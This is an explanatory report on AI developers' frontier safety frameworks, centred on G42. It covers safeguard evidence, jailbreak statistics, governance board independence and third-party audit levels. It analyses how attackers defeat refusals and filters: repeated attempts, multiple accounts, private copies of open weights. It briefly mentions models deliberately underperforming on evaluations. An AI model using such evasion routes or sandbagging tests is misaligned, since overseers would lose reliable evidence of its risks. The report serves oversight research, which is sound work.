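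A few safeguards remain in published weights. Amazon says that before training it removes data that could lead to unsafe behaviour, and that it trains its models to resist malicious fine-tuning. A developer could show how well these safeguards work by reporting how much data, computing power and skill testers needed to restore the dangerous capability. Other controls are easier to avoid. NVIDIA, for example, restricts some fine-tuning in its NeMo customisation tool, but someone with the weights could use different software.

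Companies that host an open model can add their own protections. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) notes that classifiers (programs that sort text into safe and unsafe) and user monitoring may also be relevant to downstream developers. These measures can make a hosted service safer, but a malicious user can avoid them by running a private copy of the model.

Some developers allow themselves to release more dangerous models. Google DeepMind may accept the security risk of a model that has reached a critical capability level if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. When it assesses deployment safeguards, it also considers the mitigations on similarly capable public models. If those models have few, it reasons that its own release probably adds little risk.

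That reasoning is sound for a single release, since withholding a model does little good if people can download an equivalent for free. But every developer can use it, so the least careful one ends up setting the standard for the rest. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards collectively in this way. Meta has moved away from one version of the approach. Its earlier framework based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, whereas Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* uses "substantially contribute". The new wording is stricter on this point, because a model can contribute substantially even if a rival's model could do the same.

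### What evidence would show that a product meets a level

Safeguard testers leave all of a model's protections on and try to get past them, whereas capability testers remove the model's refusals. Amazon and Microsoft both commit to re-evaluating their models with the safeguards in place. In the invented example, Model B scored 71% on laboratory troubleshooting after fine-tuning. If skilled testers attacking the finished product could get no more help from it than from a search engine, the safeguards would be working.

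Anthropic's 2025 policy had one of the most detailed lists of evidence for such a claim. To meet its ASL-3 Deployment Standard, Anthropic had to:

- map the ways an attacker could cause catastrophic harm with the product;
- build several layers of defence, so that one could catch what another missed;
- show through red-teaming that attackers with realistic access and resources were highly unlikely to get consistent, seriously dangerous help;
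- show that it would find and fix jailbreaks quickly enough to prevent a meaningful increase in risk;
- decide in advance what evidence would show that the system was still within the accepted risk range.

It also needed rules for giving trusted users a version with fewer safeguards, and documentation for partners' environments. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, but the list is still a useful guide to what G42 could publish for DML 2.

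| What G42 would have to show | Useful evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A determined actor fails | A red-team report with the testers' skills, hours, tools and number of accounts | "Experts tested the model extensively" |
| The actor cannot get dangerous help reliably | Success rates over many attempts at each task, with experts grading the answers | A refusal rate from one attempt per question |
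| Monitoring works | The share of planted misuse it detects, and the time until staff respond | The number of accounts suspended |
| The whole product meets the standard | Tests of each version that customers can buy | Tests of the model on the company's own servers |

The number of suspended accounts is weak evidence because it could rise when monitoring improves or when more people try to misuse the product. If the company plants a known number of misuse attempts, it can calculate how many its monitoring missed. A model can reach a 100% refusal rate by refusing everything, so the company should also report how often the product refuses legitimate questions. That rate also matters because customers may press the company to loosen a filter that blocks too much of their work.

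### Why repeated attempts matter

A high refusal rate can be misleading when people can try repeatedly. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests, and a filter catches 90% of the harmful answers that remain. If the two layers fail independently, 1 in 200 harmful requests succeeds (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005).

A determined attacker will try more than once. If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (0.995)ⁿ, which is about 10% after 20 attempts and about 63% after 200. Suspending an account after 20 attempts keeps the attacker's chance near 10%, unless they open ten accounts and get all 200 attempts. Detection rates, response times and checks on new accounts therefore matter as much as the refusal rate.

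The independence assumption also favors the developer. Attackers look for prompts that defeat both layers at once, and a prompt that has worked once may keep working, so the safeguards on a deployed model could be much weaker than the multiplication suggests.

A small test cannot show that jailbreaks succeed only very rarely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives a jailbreak success rate below 1% as an example of a measurable standard. If testers make 50 attempts and all fail, the true rate could still be well above 1%. They would need about 300 consecutive failures to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%, and that confidence would apply only to the kinds of attack they had tried.

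In its 2025 framework, OpenAI says it identifies an efficacy threshold for each safeguard and ways to measure efficacy. But the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) found that the framework gave only illustrative examples of safeguards and their efficacy assessments. OpenAI released GPT-5 with safeguards for High biological and chemical capability, including refusal training, classifiers that monitored use in real time, and enforcement against individual accounts. G42 lists similar measures at DML 2. A list of measures cannot show which level a product has reached, because it does not distinguish a weak filter from a strong one.

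### xAI's numbers and G42's descriptions

xAI's two limits for releasing a model, fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries answered and a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, are both numerical. xAI developed the query benchmark with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. MASK compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure.

A numerical limit is binding in a way that G42's descriptions are not. If xAI released a model that answered 8% of the restricted queries, it would have broken its own rule. G42 could release a product with the same result and still argue that a determined actor could not "reliably" get dangerous advice from it.

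The answer-rate limit has several weaknesses, however. It treats every restricted query alike, although one answer might repeat a textbook and another might solve the hardest step in making a weapon. The published criterion does not specify whether testers ask the questions plainly or try to jailbreak the model. The benchmark is internal, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. The average also doesn't show how the answers are distributed. A model with a 4% answer rate might always answer the same few questions and refuse the rest, or it might answer any question 4% of the time. In the second case, an attacker who asked 17 times would have an even chance of getting an answer.

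The MASK limit is narrow as well as lenient. xAI uses the benchmark to assess the risk of losing control of a model, but honesty under pressure is only part of that risk. A model might do well on MASK and still take harmful actions when it has access to tools. xAI has said it plans to add thresholds based on other benchmarks. In the framework METR reviewed in December 2025, xAI had no numerical criterion for cyberattacks and relied on its basic refusal policy, because outside tests had placed its models below human professionals.

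G42's descriptions cover much of what xAI's numbers omit. They include the kinds of attacker (state-backed ones among them), the misuse the company wants to prevent and the need to resist jailbreaks, but they don't specify what result would count as failure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored no company above 10% for numerical standards of safeguard performance. That seems harsh on xAI, whose answer-rate limit is close to such a standard, but it is fair to G42.

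G42 could keep its descriptions and add numbers. For Deployment Mitigation Level 2, it could require that a team of five experienced testers, given 200 hours but no inside knowledge of the filters, fail to get a complete answer to any of a secret set of dangerous tasks. It could also set a maximum time for detecting and stopping misuse staged as a test. Experts would dispute the figures, but outsiders could see when G42 had missed or relaxed them.

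### Using a safety case to put the evidence together

Test results alone do not show whether safeguards are enough for a particular model, so Google DeepMind prepares a safety case for any model that reaches a critical capability level. Staff develop safeguards, test them and assess how people might defeat them. A governance body then reviews the safety case before external release, although a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, may go ahead without the full assessment. Google DeepMind may revise the case if monitoring after release produces new evidence.

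For Model B, a safety case would begin with a claim such as "a person with introductory biology cannot get significant help towards a weapon from this product". G42 would support it with narrower claims that the filters stop most dangerous answers, that monitoring catches persistent attackers before they succeed, and that the weights are secure. Each would need its own evidence. The last claim is essential because the others hold only if G42 still controls the model.

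Setting out the argument makes weak points easier to find. If the red team tested only English prompts, a reviewer could ask whether the filters work in Arabic. A safety case can also show whether the required level was high enough. G42 might prove that Model B meets DML 2 without showing that DML 2 reduces the risk to an acceptable level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that no company had adequately argued that its required levels were high enough. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, partly because it explains why particular capabilities need particular levels of security.

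A safety case can still be one-sided, because the company that wants to release the product usually writes it. Readers should look for the attacks that succeeded, the assumptions the conclusion depends on, and the results that would lead the company to withdraw the product. The names of outside testers also help, although G42 treats outside verification of its deployment safeguards as optional.

### How robust current safeguards are

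In November 2025, the independent experts behind the International AI Safety Report concluded that safeguards against misuse had improved but were still fragile against sophisticated attacks and complex tasks, according to a summary by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (*Second key update*, 2025).

This finding matters for DML 3, which requires a product to withstand "sophisticated attempts" at misuse. If the finding still holds, a company that claims to have reached DML 3 is claiming better safeguards than the experts found to be typical, and should publish unusually strong evidence. DML 4, which involves state-backed attackers, would be harder still to meet. Safeguards may have improved since late 2025, but the models they protect have also become more capable, which gives attackers more to gain from breaking the safeguards.

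G42's rule requires the company to restrict a model's deployment when nobody knows how to reach the required mitigation level. If a model needed DML 3 but sophisticated attacks still defeated the best available safeguards, G42 would have to limit access to it, however many monitoring and filtering tools it had installed.

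## Governance boards: who decides, and how independent they are

Suppose G42's testers report their results on Model B, from the invented example, to management. Someone has to judge whether the help Model B gave novices counts as "enabling" them under G42's biological threshold, and whether the filters are good enough for Deployment Mitigation Level 2, because the framework's wording settles neither question. If that person wants the product on sale, the wording leaves plenty of room to find that the model is below the threshold.

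G42 gave this oversight role to a Frontier AI Governance Board. According to the text of the framework that METR reproduces, its members are the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel. All four are company officers. The board has four listed duties:

- make sure the framework is well designed and properly implemented, and propose updates;
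- routinely review G42's most capable models for compliance;
- investigate reports of non-compliance, and escalate material cases to the Executive Leadership Committee;
- develop a plan for responding to non-compliance.

G42's Executive Leadership Committee also approves any changes to the framework. It therefore has authority over the governance board on both framework changes and serious breaches.

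The board's four listed duties do not include approving or stopping a release. The board may still have this power, because the list is not exhaustive and G42 also gives the board general oversight of "all frontier model operations". But G42's rules require it to restrict a model with inadequate safeguards, and the listed duties do not specify who imposes the restriction.

The board would also sometimes have to investigate itself. If G42 cleared a dangerous model because the board had approved a poor testing procedure, the same board would be responsible for investigating the failure.

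### "Independent governance mechanisms"

G42 advertised "independent governance mechanisms" when it announced the framework, and named the board's members: Andrew Jackson, Chief Responsible AI Officer; Adele O'Herlihy, Head of Responsible AI; Alexander Trafton, Head of Technology Risk; and Martin Edelman, General Counsel. No member came from outside G42, so the board was not independent of the company. The phrase could still mean that the members were independent of the teams building the models, which is a weaker but useful kind of independence. Lawyers and risk managers usually work outside product teams.

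Jackson did not meet even this weaker standard. The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025) described him as the board's leader. He was also chief executive of Inception, a G42 subsidiary that had developed the Arabic language model Jais with a university in Abu Dhabi and the chipmaker Cerebras, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Inception also built the evaluation suite behind G42's X-Risks Leaderboard, a public platform that measures models' risks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. If Inception had submitted a new model, Jackson would have led both the company that wanted to release it and the board that reviewed it, and his staff might have supplied the tests.

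G42 could have managed this conflict by requiring Jackson to step aside whenever the board reviewed an Inception model, but the announcement mentions no such rule. Going by their titles, O'Herlihy probably reported to Jackson. If so, only Trafton and Edelman could have opposed Jackson without contradicting their own manager.

### What G42 described in October 2025

Eight months later, G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) set out a larger governance structure that covers all of the company's AI work. This structure does not include the Frontier AI Governance Board under that name.

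| Body | Main job | Power over a project |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | Sets strategy and gives final approval to policies | Strategic authority over AI governance |
| Frontier AI Governance & Sensitive Use Case Committee | Reviews frontier models and sensitive or high-risk uses | Approval before deployment |
| Review Committee | Reviews AI products that G42 builds or buys, and investigates incidents | Can recommend changes, request safeguards or, in extreme cases, halt a project |
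| Responsible AI Team | Runs the process from day to day | Signs off on projects |

The frontier committee may be the old board under a new name. G42 says it oversees "model compliance, safety protocols, and incident response", the same words it used for the board in February. However, a February 2026 copy of G42's online summary of the framework still names the Frontier AI Governance Board. Either G42 replaced the board without updating the summary, or it has two bodies with overlapping duties. An amended framework would show which, because the Executive Leadership Committee has to approve any change.

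The new arrangement is stronger in one important respect, because the frontier committee approves uses of AI before deployment, a power missing from the board's listed duties. G42 also says that a proposed project does not go ahead if either committee finds it too risky and the team cannot reduce the risk, which on paper gives each committee a veto.

G42's Review Committee has the best claim to independence. G42 calls it an independent evaluation body with "no conflicts of interest with any team within the Group". This description covers conflicts with teams, but does not establish that the members are independent of G42's management or that their pay is unaffected by the success of the products they review. G42 does not name the members or give the rules that keep them free of conflicts. The committee also supports project teams through the review process, so it may judge work it helped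 to prepare.

G42 describes one of its committees as free of conflicts, but it sends its assessments of frontier models to the other, for which it makes no similar claim. The company's workflow diagram shows both committees reviewing high-risk systems before launch, while the passage on risk assessment describes an escalation from one to the other. If the diagram is right, the committee described as free of conflicts would take part in the decision on Model B, but if the passage is right, it might only pass the file to the other committee.

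G42 also does not make clear who has the final say. The committees approve products and inform the Responsible AI Team of their assessments, but the team is responsible for "signing off on projects". A project probably needs both the committee's approval and the team's sign-off. G42 does not explain what happens if the committee refuses Model B and the team, or a senior executive, wants to proceed.

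The Executive Council is the highest of these bodies. It gets its authority from G42's chief executive, who could presumably narrow that authority or revoke it. The council reports to G42's board of directors and, when required, to shareholders, so people above the chief executive may hear about problems. But G42 does not commit to telling the directors each time someone overrides a committee.

G42 said in October 2025 that it had written the council's terms of reference, including its composition and meeting frequency, and that the council was "ready to actively engage". This suggests that the council had done little or no work by then. G42's phased plan had allowed until August 2025 to set up governance structures. That plan may not have covered the council, but the council's late start is a reason to ask for the dates of its meetings.

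#### Exemptions

G42 also allows temporary exceptions to its Responsible AI Policy. A business leader who expects not to comply must ask for approval in advance, and someone must be responsible for restoring compliance by the time the exception expires. The company lists the Frontier AI Safety Framework among the initiatives that put this policy into practice, so the same procedure may apply to the framework too.

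Temporary exemptions are reasonable for minor requirements, such as a late training course or an incomplete form, but they would be dangerous for a capability threshold because G42 could put Model B on the market for a "defined period" before its safeguards met the required level. G42 could prevent this by stating that no one may grant exemptions from the framework's thresholds and mitigation levels. If it wants to keep the option, it should require the frontier committee's consent and publish the number of exemptions each year.

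### Changes of personnel

At least two of the four original members have since changed jobs. In February 2026 G42 listed Jackson as Group Chief AI Officer, and the Milken Institute's *Ashish Koshy* profile lists Koshy as chief executive of Inception. Jackson's departure from Inception removed one conflict of interest, but his new post creates a wider one if it makes him responsible for AI development across the group. A February 2026 photo caption in Mid-East.Info identifies Fabrice Ciais as G42's vice-president for responsible AI.

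G42's leadership page now lists Edelman as a member of the company's board and general counsel of its American business. Bashar AlRosan is the group's chief legal and compliance officer. None of the ten executives on the page has "responsible AI" in their title, which suggests that the Chief Responsible AI Officer, if G42 still has one, is not among the company's most senior managers.

The framework assigns the seats to posts rather than to named people. This normally makes it easy to replace a member who leaves, but it works badly when the posts themselves change. It is unclear whether AlRosan has taken over the General Counsel's seat, whether Edelman has kept it, or who holds the seat meant for the Chief Responsible AI Officer. G42 could resolve this with almost no effort by publishing a dated list of members.

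According to the same page, Mansoor Al Mansoori, chief executive of G42 International, is responsible for commercial growth and for strengthening governance, compliance and risk management. Giving both jobs to a senior executive can help, because he has the authority to make business units cooperate. But he is also responsible for the growth that suffers when a risk review delays a sale.

The page also lists G42's investors: Mubadala (an Abu Dhabi state investment company), the American private-equity firm Silver Lake, Microsoft and the Dalio Family Office. It does not give their voting rights, which readers would need to work out who could replace the chief executive, and so who ultimately controls the Executive Council.

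### Tests of independence

A board can be independent in some respects and not in others, so asking six specific questions is more useful than asking whether it is independent overall. The table applies these questions to G42, mainly using its October 2025 report.

| Question | Good evidence of independence | What G42 has disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the members? | Directors or an outside body, with published grounds for removal | The council's authority comes from the chief executive; the report gives no appointment rules for the committees |
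| Who employs them? | At least some members have no salary, shares or contracts from the company | All four original board members were G42 officers; the report names no committee members |
| What may they see? | Full test results, including failures, and direct access to the testers | A repository holds each model's updates, tests and risk assessments, but G42 does not specify the committees' access |
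| Can they block a release? | No launch without their written consent | G42 requires approval before launch but does not explain who can override a refusal |
| Do they have a budget? | Money to commission tests without asking the project team | The report mentions none |
| May they publish dissent? | A right to state their reasons publicly, or at least to directors and regulators | The report mentions none |

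G42 does best on the power to block a release. That power is much less useful if committee members see only what the project team chooses to show them, because they have no reason to refuse a release over a successful jailbreak they never learn about. G42 gives staff some ways to report problems. An outside company runs its anonymous hotline, G42 Voice, and each business unit has a "Responsible AI Ambassador" who can contact the Responsible AI Team directly. But the head of the unit appoints the ambassador, who may hesitate to report a problem that would embarrass that manager.

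The council is also supposed to ensure that employees have incentives to raise concerns. The same sentence makes it responsible for "removing disincentives for neglecting" governance steps, which is presumably a drafting error, because read literally it would make those steps easier to skip.

Model B's uplift study illustrates why a committee needs its own budget. In the study, 9 of 30 novices succeeded with the model and 3 of 30 without it. If the model gave novices no help, a gap at least that large in its favour would still appear by chance in about 1 in 20 studies of this size. A careful committee might therefore want a study with 200 novices before clearing the model or imposing costly restrictions. Without its own money, it must ask the managers who want to launch the product to pay for a study that could stop the launch.

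The rules for appointing and removing members affect all the other tests. Members who can lose their jobs after one unpopular decision may never use their veto. A fixed term, with removal only by the directors and for stated reasons, would give them some protection. G42 should also decide what happens when the board's four members split evenly, and the safest rule is to hold back the release.

### Who has the last word at other developers

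METR's comparison of framework texts supports a similar analysis of other companies. The OpenAI entry also draws on the decision-making appendix of the company's 2025 Preparedness Framework.

| Developer | Who decides | Who can oversee or overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (policy version 2.2) | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board of directors, which approves changes to the policy |
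| OpenAI (2025 framework) | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The board, through its Safety and Security Committee |
| Microsoft | The executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | The board, with independent internal audit |
| Amazon | Senior leadership | Not specified |
| Naver | The board or its risk management committee | No higher body within the framework |
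| Cohere | The chief scientist | The chief executive, who delegates the authority |

Of these six, only Naver routinely gives its board the final decision. But a centre within the company discusses potential risks first, and a working group decides which of them to raise with the board, so the directors may never hear of a problem the working group thinks is minor.

Magic's engineers must immediately tell the company's leadership and board of directors if a model exceeds the benchmark threshold, and a staff member reports the latest scores to the board every quarter. Magic's directors are therefore more likely than Naver's to learn about a problem in time, though they have less power over the outcome. G42 could adopt both practices.

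#### Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is an employee whose job is to reduce catastrophic risk, mainly by ensuring that the company designs and implements its policy effectively. Under version 2.2 of the policy, which Anthropic has since replaced, the officer made decisions with the chief executive after internal teams had commented on the capability and safeguards reports. Staff could report suspected non-compliance to the officer anonymously.

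Naming one officer makes it easy to know whom to hold responsible. But the officer works for the company, and the role can go to someone with a large stake in its success. Jared Kaplan, who took over the role in October 2024, is a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is further from management. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect some of the company's directors, so the trust is fairly independent in terms of appointment and employment. Under version 2.2, the board had to consult the trust before changing the policy but did not need its consent. The trust had no stated role in approving individual models, so its influence on a release would be indirect, through the directors it had chosen.

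#### OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which consists of employees, approves the company's threat models (accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm), reviews the evidence on models and safeguards, and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. When OpenAI gave the committee its oversight role in September 2024, the company said the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed.

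OpenAI's structure combines insiders who know the models with directors who have formal authority over management. Its weakness is that a release goes ahead on management's decision unless the directors step in, whereas at Naver the board has to decide. The directors also need to learn before the launch if management and the advisory group disagree. OpenAI commits to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of its recommendation, with limits for sensitive information. Automatically notifying the board whenever management rejects the group's advice would be a stronger safeguard.

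#### Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere

At Microsoft, staff must make a written case that they have reduced a model's risk to low or medium, that its benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the planned safeguards will allow a secure release. The executive officers who run the AI governance programme then decide whether to approve it, and must assess whether staff made the case in good faith. Their role gives them some distance from the product team, but they can delegate the final decision, and Microsoft does not specify how junior the delegate can be.

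Amazon's testers report a crossed threshold to the senior vice-president in charge of developing the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. The senior vice-president needs to know because their team will have to fix the problem, but they also have the most to lose from a delay. Sending the report to the other two makes it harder to suppress.

Cohere has the simplest arrangement. The chief executive delegates final authority to the chief scientist, who decides whether a product is safe, secure and ready for customers. This makes it clear who is responsible for a bad decision. But a chief scientist is usually closely involved in building the models, and with a single decision-maker, nobody else can formally vote against a decision.

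### Has any of these bodies stopped a release?

These texts establish who has formal authority. Evidence that an oversight body had used its authority would include a dated refusal, a record of the changes it demanded, or a system card recording that the body had rejected an earlier launch application. A delay announced by the chief executive is weaker evidence, because management may have chosen it, and it does not show that the body could have imposed a delay against management's wishes.

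G42's October 2025 report gives no example of a project that a committee delayed, changed or halted. This is limited evidence of how strong the committees are, because they were new and G42 may regard refusals as confidential. G42 could still publish how many projects each committee reviews, approves with conditions and refuses each year, and how often someone overrules it. A committee that approved everything would not necessarily be weak, because teams may fix problems before they apply. The number of conditional approvals would help to distinguish such a committee from one that approves projects without scrutiny.

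Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review releases of their most capable models. In 2022, Microsoft ran limited tests of an early version of GPT-4 in India before the board had reviewed it. Microsoft first disputed this account, then confirmed it in 2024. The board failed to prevent the tests because the product team could reach users without the board's approval. A technical control would be more reliable. For example, G42 could configure its systems so that nobody can deploy a frontier model to customers until the committee has entered its approval.

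### Insiders, outsiders and the lesson of internal audit

Employees are useful on a governance board because they know which test results look suspicious, can question the engineers directly, and can meet within an hour if someone steals a model's weights. A company can also show them details of dangerous capabilities that it would hesitate to send to outsiders. NVIDIA uses this kind of knowledge by interviewing its engineers about early signs of risk that formal evaluations might miss. It says its separate risk teams have the authority to intervene in development schedules and product launches.

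Outside board members are better placed to oppose a launch because their careers do not depend on it and they are less likely to share the assumptions of the people who built the product. But they usually work part-time and rely on employees for information. Without access to test results, an outside majority could be less effective than one stubborn employee. A company can also choose agreeable outsiders, pay them well and decline to renew their terms if they cause trouble.

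Internal audit, the department that checks a company's own controls, can combine knowledge of the business with some independence from its executives. Internal auditors are employees, but in well-run companies their head reports to a committee of non-executive directors, which also has a say in that person's appointment, budget and removal. This gives the executives they examine less power to silence them.

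The WorldCom fraud shows why this reporting line matters. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper, the American telecoms company's head of internal audit, was investigating accounting entries that led back to the finance department. The chief financial officer, to whom she reported, asked her to postpone the work. She went instead to the chair of the board's audit committee, and the company soon disclosed that it had misreported about $3.8 billion of expenses. Cooper's inside knowledge helped her find the fraud, but she also needed someone above the chief financial officer who would listen.

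The European Union's code of practice, in the passages METR reproduces, similarly separates four responsibilities: overseeing risk management, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. The assurance should go to the body that supervises management or to another suitable independent body. G42's original board combined parts of all four responsibilities and escalated serious breaches to executives.

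G42 could fix this by keeping the experts on its frontier committee, adding two members with no other ties to the company, and having the directors appoint and remove everyone on it. The committee could then report its refusals, and any attempt to override them, straight to the directors. The chief executive might still get his way over Model B, but he would have to persuade directors whom he did not appoint and who had read the committee's objections.

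## External reviews and third-party audits

The directors can judge the committee's objections to Model B only if the test results they read are accurate. In the invented example, G42's own staff chose the reference model, ran the uplift study and attacked the filters. An outsider could check that work. But companies use terms such as "audit" and "external review" for at least six different jobs, and a company can do well in one and badly in another.

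### Six kinds of outside check

A review of a framework's text is the easiest kind to do because the reviewer needs only the published document. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* is one example. The reviewer can find vague thresholds or missing commitments, but a company could get a perfect score without having run any tests.

In a check of procedural compliance, the reviewer compares the framework's text with the company's records. For Model B, the reviewer would look for dated benchmark results, the report of the in-depth evaluation and the frontier committee's approval before launch. This check can find steps that staff skipped or finished late, but a company that follows a poor procedure can still pass.

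How the reviewer selects the records also matters. Suppose G42 had 40 models on file and had skipped a required test on four of them. A reviewer who examined five models at random would have a 57% chance of missing all four. Examining 20 would reduce that chance to about 5%. If G42 chose the models, the reviewer might never see any of the four.

Outsiders can also test a model themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that British and American government institutes found safety issues in models before release, which the developers then fixed. An outside tester might repeat the uplift study on Model B and find that the model helps more novices than G42 thought. The result would apply only to the version and settings tested. A tester with ordinary customer access would also struggle to tell whether the model lacked a dangerous capability or was refusing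 to use it.

When outsiders test safeguards, they attack the finished product with its protections on. OpenAI says in its 2025 framework that it will arrange such tests if it decides a release warrants them and good testers are available. G42 treats them as optional. Skilled testers can show that a filter fails, but a more patient attacker might still break a filter that they did not.

A company may also write a risk report arguing that the danger from its models is acceptable, and ask an outsider whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The review can expose a gap in the reasoning that no test of the model would reveal. But the reviewer works mainly from material the company has selected.

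Finally, a certification body can check a company's management system against a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. The body looks for policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and a process for correcting problems. The standard does not set a level of biological capability at which a company must withhold a model, so a certified company could still release Model B.

| Check | What it could establish about Model B | What it would leave open |
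|---|---|---|
| Review of the framework's text | Whether the biological threshold is clear enough to apply | Whether anyone applied it |
| Procedural compliance | Whether G42 ran the required tests and the committee approved the launch | Whether the tests were good enough |
| Independent testing of the model | How much the model helps novices | Whether the product's filters block that help |
| Testing of safeguards | Whether skilled attackers can defeat the filters | Whether a thief could take the weights |
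| Review of a risk report | Whether G42's evidence supports its conclusion | Evidence that G42 left out |
| Management-system certification | Whether G42 has a working process for managing AI risks | Whether the model is safe to sell |

A review of the text alone cannot count as a third-party audit, because the reviewer sees no non-public evidence. Any of the other five types of review qualifies if it meets the remaining conditions.

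### What G42 promised, and what it has published

G42 has described its annual external assessment in three ways. In the framework, as METR quotes it, G42 promises an external review "to ensure adequacy" and to benchmark its practices against industry standards. In the press release announcing the framework, G42 said the reviews would "ensure compliance". By October 2025, G42 was promising "annual external governance audits to ensure compliance".

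A reviewer hired to judge adequacy could approve G42's thresholds without learning that staff had skipped the tests on Model B, whereas a compliance auditor would have to ask for the results. The framework is the safest guide to what G42 has committed to, because changing it requires the Executive Leadership Committee's approval. But G42 has twice told the public that outsiders will check its compliance, so it is fair to hold it to that stronger promise. G42's online summary of the framework mentions annual transparency reports but not the external review.

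The October 2025 report refers readers to the "following pages" for details of the audit process. Those pages cover international standards, document repositories and a workflow diagram whose auditing step consists of keeping documentation and carrying out "conformity assessments" as needed. G42 does not name an auditor, state the audit criteria or give a start date. "External RAI Auditing" (RAI means responsible AI) is one of the 23 initiatives under its Responsible AI Policy. G42 said that many of the 23 were under way and the rest were scheduled, but did not say which group external auditing was in.

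Web searches turn up no completed external review of G42's framework or of its compliance. The first annual review was due by February 2026, a year after the framework's publication. The October 2025 report came out before then, so the lack of a review does not count against it. Eight months after the deadline, the review is either late or unpublished. The framework does not commit G42 to publishing the result, so G42 could have completed the review without outsiders knowing. It could settle the matter by publishing a single page with the reviewer's name, the dates, the criteria and the conclusion.

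METR and SaferAI helped G42 draft its framework, so they know it well but would not be good choices to review whether it is adequate.

G42 also said it planned to "align with" ISO/IEC 42001, which a company can claim to do without the outside approval that certification requires. If G42 does obtain a certificate, its scope will matter, because a certificate can cover one subsidiary or business line and leave out the teams that train models.

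G42's model repository, which tracks each model from the design phase, would make a real audit easier. An auditor could draw models from it at random and compare their entries with the framework's requirements. The auditor would also need a way to find models that nobody had entered, such as checking records of how G42 uses its computing hardware.

### The design in *Frontier AI Auditing*

*Frontier AI Auditing* calls for auditors with deep and secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims, and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both are necessary, because a developer that claimed very little could easily pass a check of its claims. The paper's lead author, Miles Brundage, works at AVERI, an organisation that promotes independent auditing of AI.

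The proposed audits cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse;
- unintended behaviour by AI systems;
- theft of, or tampering with, models and data;
- harms that emerge from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence.

G42's two capability thresholds cover only part of the first, and its security levels deal with part of the third.

The auditors would examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one product can be misleading about the rest. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen. An auditor might:

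- clear the flagship product while a riskier version is in use inside the company;
- test a configuration that the company changes the next month, for example by loosening a filter;
- find that a model refuses dangerous requests in a chat window, but miss what it does when connected to tools;
- confirm that the public product is well protected while the servers that store the weights are not.

Any of these could happen with Model B. To avoid them, auditors would look at the company's models and systems, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. Hardware records matter because a large training run should show up in them even if nobody has mentioned it to the auditor.

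#### Assurance levels

Audits differ in how much confidence they justify, so the paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Time and access | What a favourable result would justify |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; access to several versions of one system through its programming interface, and limited internal information | Some confidence in the claims about that system, if the company's own statements are true |
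| AAL-2, moderate | At least months; deeper system access, decision records, samples of training logs, interviews across the company | More confidence in the company's practices, with key claims checked directly |
| AAL-3, high | A multi-year engagement; full access to all models, and authority to examine any area of concern | Confidence that the auditor would have caught subtle errors, and some protection against deception |
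| AAL-4, very high | Continuous verification, with a full understanding of systems, hardware and governance | Confidence that the company is not deceiving the auditor in any way that matters |

At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous capabilities, do some red-teaming and interview key staff. They can see the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and switch off the classifiers that block certain inputs and outputs. This is much better access than customers have. But auditors depend on the company's written statements for information about the organisation and how it trained the model. They might find an honest mistake, but are unlikely to detect fraud. An AAL-1 audit of one model would probably miss another that the company had not disclosed.

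AAL-2 would come much closer to the "governance audits" that G42 has promised. Auditors would read release checklists, logs of escalated problems and records of decisions, then ask staff whether decisions are made as these documents describe. They would repeat a sample of the company's evaluations, look for signs that a model was deliberately underperforming, and use statistical signatures to confirm that the model they tested is the one customers receive.

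At AAL-4, a reader could rule out material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues call this "treaty-grade", the sort of assurance that rival governments might want from each other. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year, but said AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible. They recommend that frontier developers start at AAL-1 and that those with the most advanced systems aim to reach AAL-2 soon.

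An audit's AAL describes how sure the auditor is of its conclusions, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are terrible. A press release saying a company had "achieved AAL-2" would therefore mean little without the auditor's findings.

The proposal also tries to prevent reliance on outdated audits: each finding would list the assumptions behind it and lapse automatically if a key one stopped being true. For Model B, a favourable finding could lapse when G42 fine-tuned the model, connected it to a new tool or changed its filters. The auditor would monitor fast-changing parts of the system automatically and return for major releases and serious incidents.

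#### How far the proposal applies, and how strong the case is

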